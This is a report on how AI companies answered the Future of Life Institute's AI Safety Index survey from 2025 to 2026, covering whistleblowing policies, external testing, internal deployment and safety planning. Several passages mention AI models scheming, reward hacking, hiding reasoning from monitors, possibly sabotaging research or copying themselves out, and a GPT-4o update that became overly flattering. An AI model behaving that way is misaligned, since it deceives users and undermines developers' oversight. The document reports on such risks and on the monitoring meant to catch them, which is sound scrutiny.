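# Company responses to the survey for the Summer 2025 AI Safety Index

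## The survey and which companies answered it

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report in which outside experts grade the leading AI developers on their safety practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. Four editions have appeared, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Most of the evidence behind the grades comes from public documents, but for each edition FLI also sends the companies a survey and publishes the answers. In May 2025, FLI sent the survey to seven companies. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered it, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not.

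A company that fills in the survey is giving material to an organisation that campaigns for tighter rules on its business. In 2023 FLI published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments. When the July 2025 grades came out, its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, called for "legally binding safety standards" in FLI's press release, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025). The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) attributes FLI's independence to an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) names Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, as an early supporter.

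### How the index grades a company

The 17 July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* covers seven companies that FLI chose for the performance of their best models. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; xAI; and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (called Z.ai in later editions).

FLI grades each company in six domains. It gathered evidence on 33 indicators: six on risk assessment, eight on current harms, four on safety frameworks (a company's published rules for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous), four on existential safety, five on governance and accountability, and six on information sharing. An indicator can be a test result, such as a model's score on a Stanford safety benchmark, or a fact about the company, such as whether the public can read its whistleblowing policy. One of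 the information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the survey.

FLI put the evidence in tables called grading sheets and gave them to a review panel of six outside experts. Stuart Russell and Jessica Newman work at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, David Krueger at the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. Reviewers graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the letter grades into scores on the US scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' scores within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic scored highest with 2.64, a C+, and DeepSeek lowest with 0.37, an F.

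### What FLI asked

FLI concedes that grading companies from public documents has a weakness. Companies control what they disclose, so an outsider often cannot tell a company that does little from one that does a good deal but keeps quiet about it. For example, a developer with a strict whistleblowing policy on its internal network looks much like a developer with no policy. FLI used the survey to address this problem. According to its web page for the edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the survey concentrated on matters where public disclosure remains limited. The survey is at best a partial remedy, because FLI cannot independently verify what a company claims and has to take official statements as true.

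The survey for the first edition had run to 85 questions in seven categories, cybersecurity among them. For 2025 FLI cut it to 34, in four parts:

- **Whistleblowing (16 questions).** These deal with the rules under which staff can report wrongdoing or danger: who handles a report, which concerns the policy covers, whom it protects from retaliation, and whether employment or severance agreements contain clauses that could keep people silent.
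- **External pre-deployment testing (6 questions).** This part is about safety tests by outside organisations before a model's public release. FLI tied the questions to one named model per company, for instance o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI, and wanted to know who had tested it, with what access, for how long, and with what freedom to publish.
- **Internal deployment (3 questions).** Here the subject is broad use of a model by a company's own staff, which often begins before the public can use it.
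- **Safety practices, frameworks and teams (9 questions).** This is the most mixed part. It ranges from the number of technical safety staff to emergency plans, and includes a question on whether the company has a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable.

The survey had 34 questions, the number FLI gave in its instructions to the companies. The contents list of the published report has only 33, because it includes 15 questions on whistleblowing instead of 16. An answer from OpenAI confirms the higher number. Under the third and last question on internal deployment, OpenAI wrote "See answer to Q24, above", referring to its answer to the second. If the second question on internal deployment is number 24, then 22 questions come before that part. Six of them concern external testing, which leaves 16 for whistleblowing. The contents list of the December 2025 edition, for which FLI kept the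 questions the same, also has 16. The whistleblowing table printed in July has 15 rows, one of which begins 'If "Limited"' and concerns the circumstances in which a policy protects disclosure outside the company. The question it follows up is missing from the table, so FLI probably lost it in the layout.

Most questions were multiple choice. For example, companies reported the longest continuous access an outside tester had had to the model by choosing one of five answers, from under a week to over five weeks. Other questions allowed more than one answer, and some had a box for explanations or links. Many of the lists run from weaker practice to stronger, or the reverse, so a respondent could see fairly easily which answer would look best. This matters because nobody outside the company can check the answers.

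FLI tried to make the survey easy to complete. Companies could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient, share the link among colleagues and save their progress. FLI also asked them not to include confidential information, since it planned to publish every response in full after grading. The survey could therefore add only information that companies had not already published but did not mind making public.

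FLI e-mailed the survey to the companies on 28 May 2025 and gave them until 17 June to respond. The reviewers received the grading sheets and the answers on 24 June and had until 9 July to grade.

### The answers of July 2025

Three of the seven companies (43%) replied. OpenAI added long explanations to many of its answers, while xAI mostly ticked boxes. Zhipu AI declined the whole part on whistleblowing, where choosing "Prefer not to answer" on the first question skipped the other 15. FLI still counts Zhipu AI as a respondent, which is reasonable because FLI had told companies they could skip questions. But only two companies answered questions on whistleblowing, the survey's largest subject.

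None of the four companies that did not answer the survey has a reason on record. The Future of Life Institute states only that they "have not submitted a response", and its table of survey engagement lists "None" for each. Google DeepMind came closest to commenting. Its spokesperson told The Guardian that the reports on AI companies published that day, which included separate ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". The complaint may well be justified, but the survey had given the company a chance to describe at least some of those efforts, and the spokesperson did not explain why it had not responded. The Guardian also approached Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but its article includes no reply from them.

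FLI advises reading the two Chinese companies' grades with care, because voluntary information-sharing is far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and because China already regulates generative AI, which gives firms there less incentive to regulate themselves. These differences would explain little about which companies answered the survey, since Zhipu AI replied and three large Western developers did not.

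### The record across four editions

The table shows how each company responded in every edition.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No answer |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No answer | Answered | Answered |
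| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No answer | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Public sources only | No answer | No answer | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No answer | No answer |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No answer |
| **Answered** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

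In the December 2024 round, only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with the questions themselves, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI "decided not to support this project". About half a year later, OpenAI responded in full, while the other three sent nothing. The much shorter 2025 questionnaire may have helped persuade OpenAI.

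Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the survey for the first time in the autumn. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the winter edition, records that FLI sent out the same questions on 13 October 2025, with a deadline of 31 October, and that five of eight companies answered. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which was new to the list, did not. FLI's press release, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), called this "a win for transparency" in which five leading companies "participated in the scorecard's survey for the first time". Most readers would take this to mean that all five were new participants, which is wrong because OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had answered in July, and xAI and Zhipu AI had also answered in 2024. The phrase is correct if it means that the number of participants reached five for the first time.

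In the winter edition FLI advised all three absentees to complete the survey as a way of improving their information sharing. Meta did so in the next round, which opened on 20 April 2026. xAI dropped out in the same round, having answered in each of the three earlier editions. The number of respondents therefore stayed at five while the list of companies grew to nine with the addition of Mistral, a French developer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes xAI's absence without explaining it. The questions stayed largely the same, except that FLI now wanted to know about financial and other ties between companies and their outside testers. (The text of that edition speaks of 35 questions, but the four parts in its contents list still add up to 34.)

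Companies that did not answer later surveys have said no more about their reasons than the four that did not answer in July 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on the December 2025 edition, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral objected in July 2026 that the index penalises developers that release their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let customers run and modify a model themselves. Mistral argued that these customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that openly available models are a check on the concentration of power in a few firms. It did not give this objection to FLI's grading as a reason for not answering the survey, and Meta and Zhipu AI both took part in at least one round despite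 having released model weights.

In 2026, Tegmark told Axios that more than half of the companies had taken part in the survey, where at first there had been little or no interest, and added, "It shows that they care." Participation has indeed grown since 2024, when two companies answered, although the share answering fell from 62.5% in December 2025 to 56% in July 2026. All of the growth has come from the six companies that FLI graded in its first edition, each of which has now answered at least once. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI added later, have never answered.

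## What the answers said about whistleblowing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave almost half of its survey to whistleblowing because AI companies publish very little about it. Employees may be the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously or that their company is neglecting a risk, and the company's rules help determine whether they can safely say so. According to FLI, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy in July 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments, such as a code of conduct that mentions the subject, and the other three companies had published nothing. By contrast, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens all describe their whistleblowing systems publicly.

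FLI worries that a private policy can hide restrictive terms, as OpenAI's severance papers did. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that these papers let OpenAI cancel the vested equity (shares already earned) of former employees who disparaged the company. OpenAI dropped the clauses, said it had never used them, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

The number of questions also reflects the detail of FLI's assessment, which covered 29 points of each company's policy. FLI took many of these points from international standards such as the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. Several survey questions match them, including one on whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days.

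### xAI and OpenAI compared

Zhipu AI declined this part, which left xAI and OpenAI. The table gives their main answers of July 2025 in shortened form.

| Question | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | No | Yes |
| Who oversees reports? | HR | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal department, HR |
| Does an investigation need management's approval? | Yes | No, even to bring in outside experts |
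| Who can receive a report? | HR, a public authority | Board, chief compliance or risk officer, legal department, HR, an outside third party, a public authority |
| Which of five kinds of concern does the policy cover? | All except breaches of the company's safety framework | All except misleading claims about AI capabilities |
| Does it protect reports made in good faith? | Yes | Yes |
| Whom does it protect from retaliation? | Current employees | Current employees and contractors |
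| Can staff report anonymously? | No | Yes, with technical protection |
| How do investigators get technical expertise? | None of the listed ways | They may consult the company's AI experts in confidence |
| What deadlines apply? | None | None |
| Which of seven forms of retaliation does it ban? | All except harassment and exclusion from meetings | All seven |
| What penalties for retaliation does it specify? | None | Disciplinary consequences |
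| Do agreements contain clauses that could deter disclosure? | No | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure |

xAI employees could report concerns internally only to HR, and could not do so anonymously. Nobody could investigate a report until management approved, even if the complaint was about management. The alternative was to go straight to a public authority. xAI said it protected disclosure outside the company when there was an imminent risk of serious harm or a "reasonable fear of physical harm".

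These answers are fairly believable because they make xAI look bad. The company could see the stronger options and still chose the weakest one on investigations, anonymity, expertise, deadlines and penalties. But when FLI asked companies with a private policy why they kept it private, xAI replied, "Only applies to xAI employees". This is hardly a reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies to its own personnel. xAI also said that its policy protects only current employees from retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with its answer that former employees and contractors have "limited" protection.

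xAI gave better answers than OpenAI on two questions. It said that staff could report misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or evaluators, an option that OpenAI did not tick. It also said that its employment, separation and settlement agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI acknowledged confidentiality clauses that "could impact some forms of public disclosure", with exceptions for internal reports and regulators. It said that it has no non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company), except where an individual and the company have agreed not to disparage each other. OpenAI (2026) later explained that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make legally protected disclosures.

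xAI probably has some confidentiality clauses. It may have read the question as covering only clauses aimed at safety concerns, while OpenAI counted any clause that might restrict raising them. If so, the two companies' contracts may differ less than their answers suggest.

FLI asked which of seven forms of retaliation a company's policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI ticked all seven but objected to the question, commenting that its policy forbids retaliation in general. "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded", it wrote, the law already makes clear that retaliation can include dismissal, demotion or a cut in pay. The objection has some force, because a general ban can be as broad as a list. But FLI had asked about explicit prohibitions, and OpenAI's policy at the time named only one of the seven, harassment. In the next round, OpenAI kept the comment but left the boxes blank, which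 was more accurate.

### What OpenAI had already published

Most of OpenAI's answers repeated its three-page Raising Concerns Policy, which was already public (OpenAI, 2024). Employees and "extended workers" could report to a manager, HR, the legal department or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who reported in good faith, even if the concern turned out to be unfounded, and said that staff who did retaliate could be disciplined or dismissed. People were also free to approach government agencies. The policy set no deadlines, and OpenAI said only that people who gave their names "may be provided with feedback".

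The company wrote in its survey response that investigators can hire outside experts without approval and consult its AI experts in confidence, and that staff can report to board members or a chief compliance officer. The policy does not include these details. The statement about confidentiality and mutual non-disparagement clauses is probably the most useful addition, given the events of 2024.

In two places, OpenAI's answers made its policy sound more generous than it was. OpenAI told FLI that the policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. But the policy's entry on AI safety mentioned only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. Staff who disagreed with a product launch, for example, had to raise it with the team responsible for the launch, and OpenAI did not treat their complaint as a report of misconduct.

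The other case concerns a question about disclosure outside the company, which is missing from the July 2025 table but appears in the December edition. FLI asks whether a policy protects employees who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest answer, and noted that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies, but the policy does not protect employees who talk to journalists.

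Neither answer is plainly false, but OpenAI gave itself the benefit of the doubt in both, even though anyone could check them against the published text. Answers about private policies therefore deserve at least as much caution.

FLI found no public document on xAI's whistleblowing rules, and everything outsiders learned about them in July 2025 came from the company's 16 survey answers.

### Later answers from the other companies

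Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered these questions for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had a non-public policy and referred to its transparency hub, a website with a short passage on the subject. It added, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future." Anthropic said that its investigators can act without management's approval, that staff can report anonymously, and that the policy covers all five kinds of concern and protects all six groups FLI listed, including former employees and suppliers. Like xAI in July, it said that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter disclosure. It skipped several questions, including the one on deadlines.

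Google DeepMind described the strongest system. It matched Anthropic on investigations, concerns and protected groups, and it is the only company to have chosen the top answer on deadlines in any edition. Under that answer, a company acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reports the outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the whistleblower may go to the company's leadership or to regulators. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind acknowledged having clauses that limit public disclosure.

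Google DeepMind also ticked the box for having a public whistleblowing policy, linked to Google's code of conduct, and mentioned "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". The Future of Life Institute disagreed, stating in the July 2026 edition of the index that Google DeepMind has no public-facing policy, although the code does set out reporting channels and ban retaliation.

If these answers are accurate, FLI was right to suspect that companies with little on the public record may still have substantial rules. Both companies described better protection than xAI's, and on some questions better than OpenAI's. But their answers date from October 2025, so they do not show what rules either company had when it ignored the survey that summer.

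xAI's own answers changed a great deal between the two rounds:

- **Stronger:** The legal and compliance department now oversaw reports instead of HR. Investigators no longer needed management's approval, and staff could report anonymously.
- **Weaker:** The policy now covered only violations of laws and regulations, where in July it had also covered safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety standards and misleading communications. xAI had listed five banned forms of retaliation in July and now listed none.

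xAI did not repeat its claim that its agreements contain no deterrent clauses; it left that question blank. It may have rewritten its policy within five months, or a different employee may have filled in the form and read the same policy differently. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the policy is still private.

Meta answered for the first time in the July 2026 edition. It reported a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that its personnel can access and that it summarises publicly in its code of conduct. It gave the same strong answers as Anthropic and Google DeepMind on investigations, concerns and protected groups. Meta also said it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework, with an anonymous option. It gave no answer on deadlines. It also gave none on clauses that could deter disclosure, although it has used a non-disparagement agreement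 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

In the same round, Google DeepMind reported no changes, and Zhipu AI again skipped this part. Anthropic answered most of the questions it had left blank, but not the one on deadlines.

### Which companies have published a policy since

In July 2025 FLI recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish their full whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, campaigned for the same thing. One company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which doesn't name the company.

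Of the four, only Anthropic has published any of its policy. It did so by 18 December 2025, about seven weeks after the deadline for the survey in which it had promised to share more. The published document, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls partial, covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to inquire informally about possible breaches. Its broader policy, on violations of law and of other company rules, remains internal.

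In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. Under the new policy (OpenAI, 2026), the company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring special circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. AI safety concerns are now a separate category, which covers inadequate safeguards and risks from new capabilities as well as broken rules. The compliance team reviews these concerns and can pass them to a committee of the board, but OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation.

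OpenAI's July 2026 survey answers reflect some of these changes. The company now reports deadlines and protection for five of the six groups on FLI's list. The new policy covers the sixth group, former employees, only in an appendix for the European Union.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among leading AI companies and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. According to AIWI, the policy still lacks a way to appeal the outcome of a report and an explicit commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires during an investigation.

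By July 2026, FLI had still found no public whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud refers to whistleblower rules in its code of ethics, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but neither company has published its rules.

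## What the answers said about testing, internal use and safety planning

The survey's other 18 questions cover external testing, internal deployment and safety planning. Zhipu AI answered these as well, so there are three companies to compare.

The companies gave four kinds of answers: specific facts, such as a tester's name or a number of staff; ticked boxes with no further detail; references to documents they had already published; and refusals. xAI answered 11 of the 18 questions, ten of them only by ticking boxes. The other seven questions were follow-ups that did not apply to it. Zhipu AI also mostly ticked boxes, usually ones indicating strong practices, but declined to answer when FLI asked for names, numbers or plans. OpenAI provided most of the specific facts and nearly all of the references.

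### External testing before release

FLI first asked whether independent organisations had tested each company's best model for dangerous capabilities before release. xAI had commissioned no such tests of Grok 3 and skipped the rest of this part.

OpenAI named five organisations that had tested o3, according to the answers published by the Future of Life Institute. The US AI Safety Institute tested the model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same areas, plus chemistry, autonomy and an early version of OpenAI's safeguards. METR, a nonprofit, measured how well o3 works on its own and whether it games its tasks (reward hacking). Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and the security firm Pattern Labs tested for hacking skills. OpenAI said it had paid some private consultants, but that their payment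 did not depend on what they found.

Most of this was already in the o3 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Two of the sentences also appear almost word for word in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. The new information in the survey was the terms on which the testers worked.

At least one tester had access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testing only the public version may show how often the model refuses to help with an attack, but not how much help it could give. FLI also listed two deeper levels of access, fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's internals, but no company has ticked either in any round. The longest continuous access to o3 lasted between two and three weeks. Testers could send more queries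 than paying customers, up to a cap, and could ask OpenAI not to store them, although OpenAI did not always find this technically feasible.

OpenAI let testers publish freely only if they ran their tests on the released model. Anything they learned before the release fell under a non-disclosure agreement, and they needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI also had "the final say for what content goes in System Cards", so a reader of the card cannot know whether it omits an unwelcome finding. Still, METR published its own report on o3.

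OpenAI was probably too general when it wrote that testers had received both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists only early versions for METR, which had 15 days to test them.

Zhipu AI also said that it had commissioned external tests, but its explanation suggests that it may only have planned them. It wrote, "We intend to share our model with certain independent organizations", and declined to name them. The question was about tests before the release of GLM-4 Plus, which was already public, so a plan to share the model did not answer it. Zhipu AI used the future tense again when FLI asked whether it stores testers' queries. Yet it also reported that a tester had had more than three weeks of access, with no limit on queries. It ticked four publication arrangements, ranging from complete freedom to company redactions, without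 saying which applied to which testers.

xAI and Zhipu AI both changed their answers in the next round, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in December 2025. xAI reported external tests of Grok 4 on terms that look better than OpenAI's, because a tester had more than five weeks and access to a helpful-only model. But xAI did not name any testers, so no one can check its account with them. Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, said CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, had examined "General Safety Issues". In July 2026, Z.ai reported no external tests.

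In autumn 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported external tests in their answers. Anthropic mostly referred FLI to its system cards and left the questions on access, time and query limits blank. Google DeepMind answered all six questions. It named three testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis). It said that one of them had more than three weeks of access with the relevant safety filters off, although some of the testing continued after the release. It reported publishing the findings only in its own summary, over which it has the final say. In 2026, Meta named eight organisations and what they had worked on, but did not say what those organisations may publish.

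The Future of Life Institute added a question that year about testers' independence. In its answer, OpenAI listed the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, and listed the same three as having no material commercial dependence on it. It left Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) off both lists, which suggests that it pays them. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and both companies say that payment does not depend on the results. In a separate account of its external testing, OpenAI writes that the outside teams "apply their own methods".

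### Internal deployment

FLI counts internal deployment as broad when many teams have access to a model for normal use. At that point a dangerous model could already do harm, for example by sabotaging the company's research.

OpenAI said that the external tests of o3 ended only after broad internal deployment. It repeated this unflattering answer in both later rounds. Zhipu AI said that its external tests for scheming, cyberattack skills and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came before such deployment, but it is doubtful whether those tests took place.

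The other two questions were about rules for internal use. xAI had no formal risk requirements and reported one safeguard in the table from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was logging everything staff typed and the model produced and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI said that it had formal requirements, less strict than those for a public release, and ticked five of the six safeguards on the list, including limits on staff access to helpful-only models and live monitoring that edits suspicious outputs. The sixth option, a plan to start logging in the future, did not apply because Zhipu AI said it already logged. FLI had found no public evidence of any such safeguards at Zhipu AI.

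OpenAI ticked no boxes and referred to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It said that models at the "Critical" level of capability would need extra safeguards even during development, and that it had no such models. The answer does not show whether OpenAI logged or monitored internal use at the time. It also does not mention that, according to FLI's grading sheet, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use as soon as a model reaches the lower "High" level in cybersecurity.

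Later answers from the other companies add little. The Future of Life Institute's table shows that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind said in 2025 whether its external tests had ended before broad internal use. In July 2026, at most one of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed this.

OpenAI's answer became much more informative in 2026. The company acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could plausibly sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It also described a system in which one of its best reasoning models reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their private reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. OpenAI said it was speeding up its work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures to prepare for using more capable systems internally.

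### Safety planning

The last part of the survey includes a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table gives shortened versions of the main answers (Future of Life Institute, July 2025).

| Question | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many technical safety staff? | Confidential | Four | "Multiple teams", no number |
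| Must the company notify authorities of an unacceptable risk? | Yes, a regulator | No | No |
| What is the status of the safety framework? | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
| Is there a plan for keeping AGI controllable? | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |
| Which of five emergency measures are in place? | Four | Two | Described in its own words |
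| Was the released model the version it had tested? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a qualification |
| Did it fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks as a test? | Yes, in at least three areas | No | No |

xAI's staff numbers are the most striking disclosure in this part. Three people worked on a mixture of long-term research and practical safeguards, and one worked on product safety. No other American company has given a number in any round, and xAI left the question blank the next time. OpenAI later named two team leaders and a list of research subjects, while Anthropic and Meta listed teams. Z.ai dropped its objection and reported 20 to 30 people in December 2025, then "10+" in July 2026. The first figure included its evaluation and post-training teams and the second only its Safety Center, so the decline may not be real.

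One survey question asked about notifying authorities of models too risky to release under a company's own rules. OpenAI has reported in every round that no written policy requires it to tell anyone outside the company about such a model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it notifies the US government when a model needs its third level of safeguards or higher. Google DeepMind says in its framework only that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk.

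All three companies described their safety frameworks as published, but only OpenAI's answer was clearly right. xAI had published a draft. FLI could find nothing published by Zhipu AI, and in the same report urged it to release the framework it had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In December 2025, Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, again described its framework as published, but in July 2026 it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". By then, Anthropic and Meta called their frameworks substantially implemented, Google DeepMind called its own fully implemented, and OpenAI still chose "in progress".

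Zhipu AI would not release its plan for AGI because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI". This is a weak reason, since such a plan is most useful before AGI arrives. In the next round it said it was still working on a plan, and in 2026 it again claimed to have an internal one. xAI first said it was working on a plan, but later answered "No". OpenAI chose "Yes, internally" but linked to a public web page, perhaps because the printed list has no option for a published plan. The page sets out general principles, such as using several layers of safeguards, and explains how they guide OpenAI's work. Anthropic and Meta have pointed to their safety frameworks, which are mainly rules for testing models and responding to specific dangers.

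xAI said it could respond to an emergency by quickly returning to an earlier version of a model or restricting what a model can do, and that it had tested both within the past year. Zhipu AI ticked these measures as well as a formal emergency plan and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. It did not claim to have held a live drill until later. OpenAI gave the only example outsiders could verify, its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o that made the model "overly flattering or agreeable". It also described response leads and staff on call, but did not mention a drill or government contacts.

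All three companies said they had released the same version of their model that they had tested. OpenAI added that it had evaluated an earlier version of o3 and repeated only the automated evaluations on the final version. Its tick was therefore somewhat generous, though its explanation made this clear. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported running all the internal evaluations in the system card on the final version. Google DeepMind admitted in 2026 that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. The same text appears in OpenAI's column of the published table, almost certainly because of a printing error.

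Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and FLI also asked companies which of three principles about this reasoning they support. Developers can read the reasoning for signs of deception, but if they train a model to remove undesirable thoughts from it, the model may learn to hide them. All three companies agreed that developers should be careful with such training. Only Zhipu AI also agreed that models should reason in ways people can understand, and only xAI also agreed that companies should disclose how they train the reasoning. OpenAI has never endorsed disclosure in the survey, but in May 2026 it did disclose that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

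One survey question concerned a demanding test in which a company fine-tunes its own model to excel at something dangerous, such as designing biological agents. This can show what an attacker might achieve by retraining the model. OpenAI considered tests of helpful-only models sufficient as long as it keeps a model's weights private. It later followed the same reasoning with gpt-oss, whose weights it released, by fine-tuning the model for biological and cyber tasks and publishing the results. Zhipu AI claimed to have done such tests in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. That would be more than either American company had done, and especially valuable for a developer that releases model weights. But FLI's reviewers found that Zhipu AI lacked even basic documentation of tests for critical risks, and by July 2026 the company claimed fine-tuning tests in at most two areas.

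## How answers and missing answers counted in the grades

When grading a company, the review panel could give it credit for answering the survey and could also use its answers as evidence of its practices. Neither made much difference to the overall ranking in July 2025, although the content of xAI's answers clearly raised its score in one of the tables the reviewers used.

### Credit for answering

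Answering the survey was one of six indicators in the Information Sharing domain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines the indicator as a report of which companies engaged with the survey "to voluntarily disclose additional information". It is the only one of the 33 indicators without a "Why This Matters" passage in the grading sheets. But FLI grouped it with participation in the G7's Hiroshima reporting scheme, which it said puts companies' reputations at stake and opens them to outside scrutiny. The same reasoning would apply to a survey whose answers FLI publishes.

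The Future of Life Institute entered either "None" or "Survey response submitted" for each company. xAI's ticked boxes therefore received the same entry as OpenAI's long explanations, but the reviewers could read both and praised OpenAI for its engagement.

FLI set no fixed credit for answering the survey and no penalty for not answering, because reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked.

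| Company | Answered? | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 3.7 (A-) | 2.64 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 3.0 (B) | 2.10 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | No | 3.0 (B) | 1.76 (C-) |
| xAI | Yes | 2.3 (C+) | 1.23 (D) |
| Meta | No | 1.0 (D) | 1.06 (D) |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | 1.0 (D) | 0.62 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | 0 (F) | 0.37 (F) |

Anthropic did not answer the survey but ranked first on both measures. The reviewers gave it credit for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions that guide its models) and for warning policymakers and the public about severe risks. Zhipu AI answered the survey but received a failing overall grade.

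Answering the survey could add only a little to a company's overall score. Suppose that reviewers had weighted the six Information Sharing indicators equally, which FLI did not ask them to do, and had given an A (4.0) for answering and an F (0) for not answering. Answering would then have added 4.0/6 = 0.67 to a company's score in that domain and, because the six domains count equally, 0.67/6 = 0.11 to its overall score. The smallest gap between companies next to each other in the ranking was 0.17, between xAI and Meta, so this credit alone could not have changed the ranking. It could have changed two letter grades, since OpenAI would have dropped to a C- with 0.11 less and Anthropic would have reached a B- with 0.11 more.

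The reviewers probably gave the survey less than a sixth of the weight in Information Sharing. If all six indicators counted equally, a company with an F for not answering could score at most 3.58, even with an A+ on the other five. Anthropic, which did not answer, scored 3.7.

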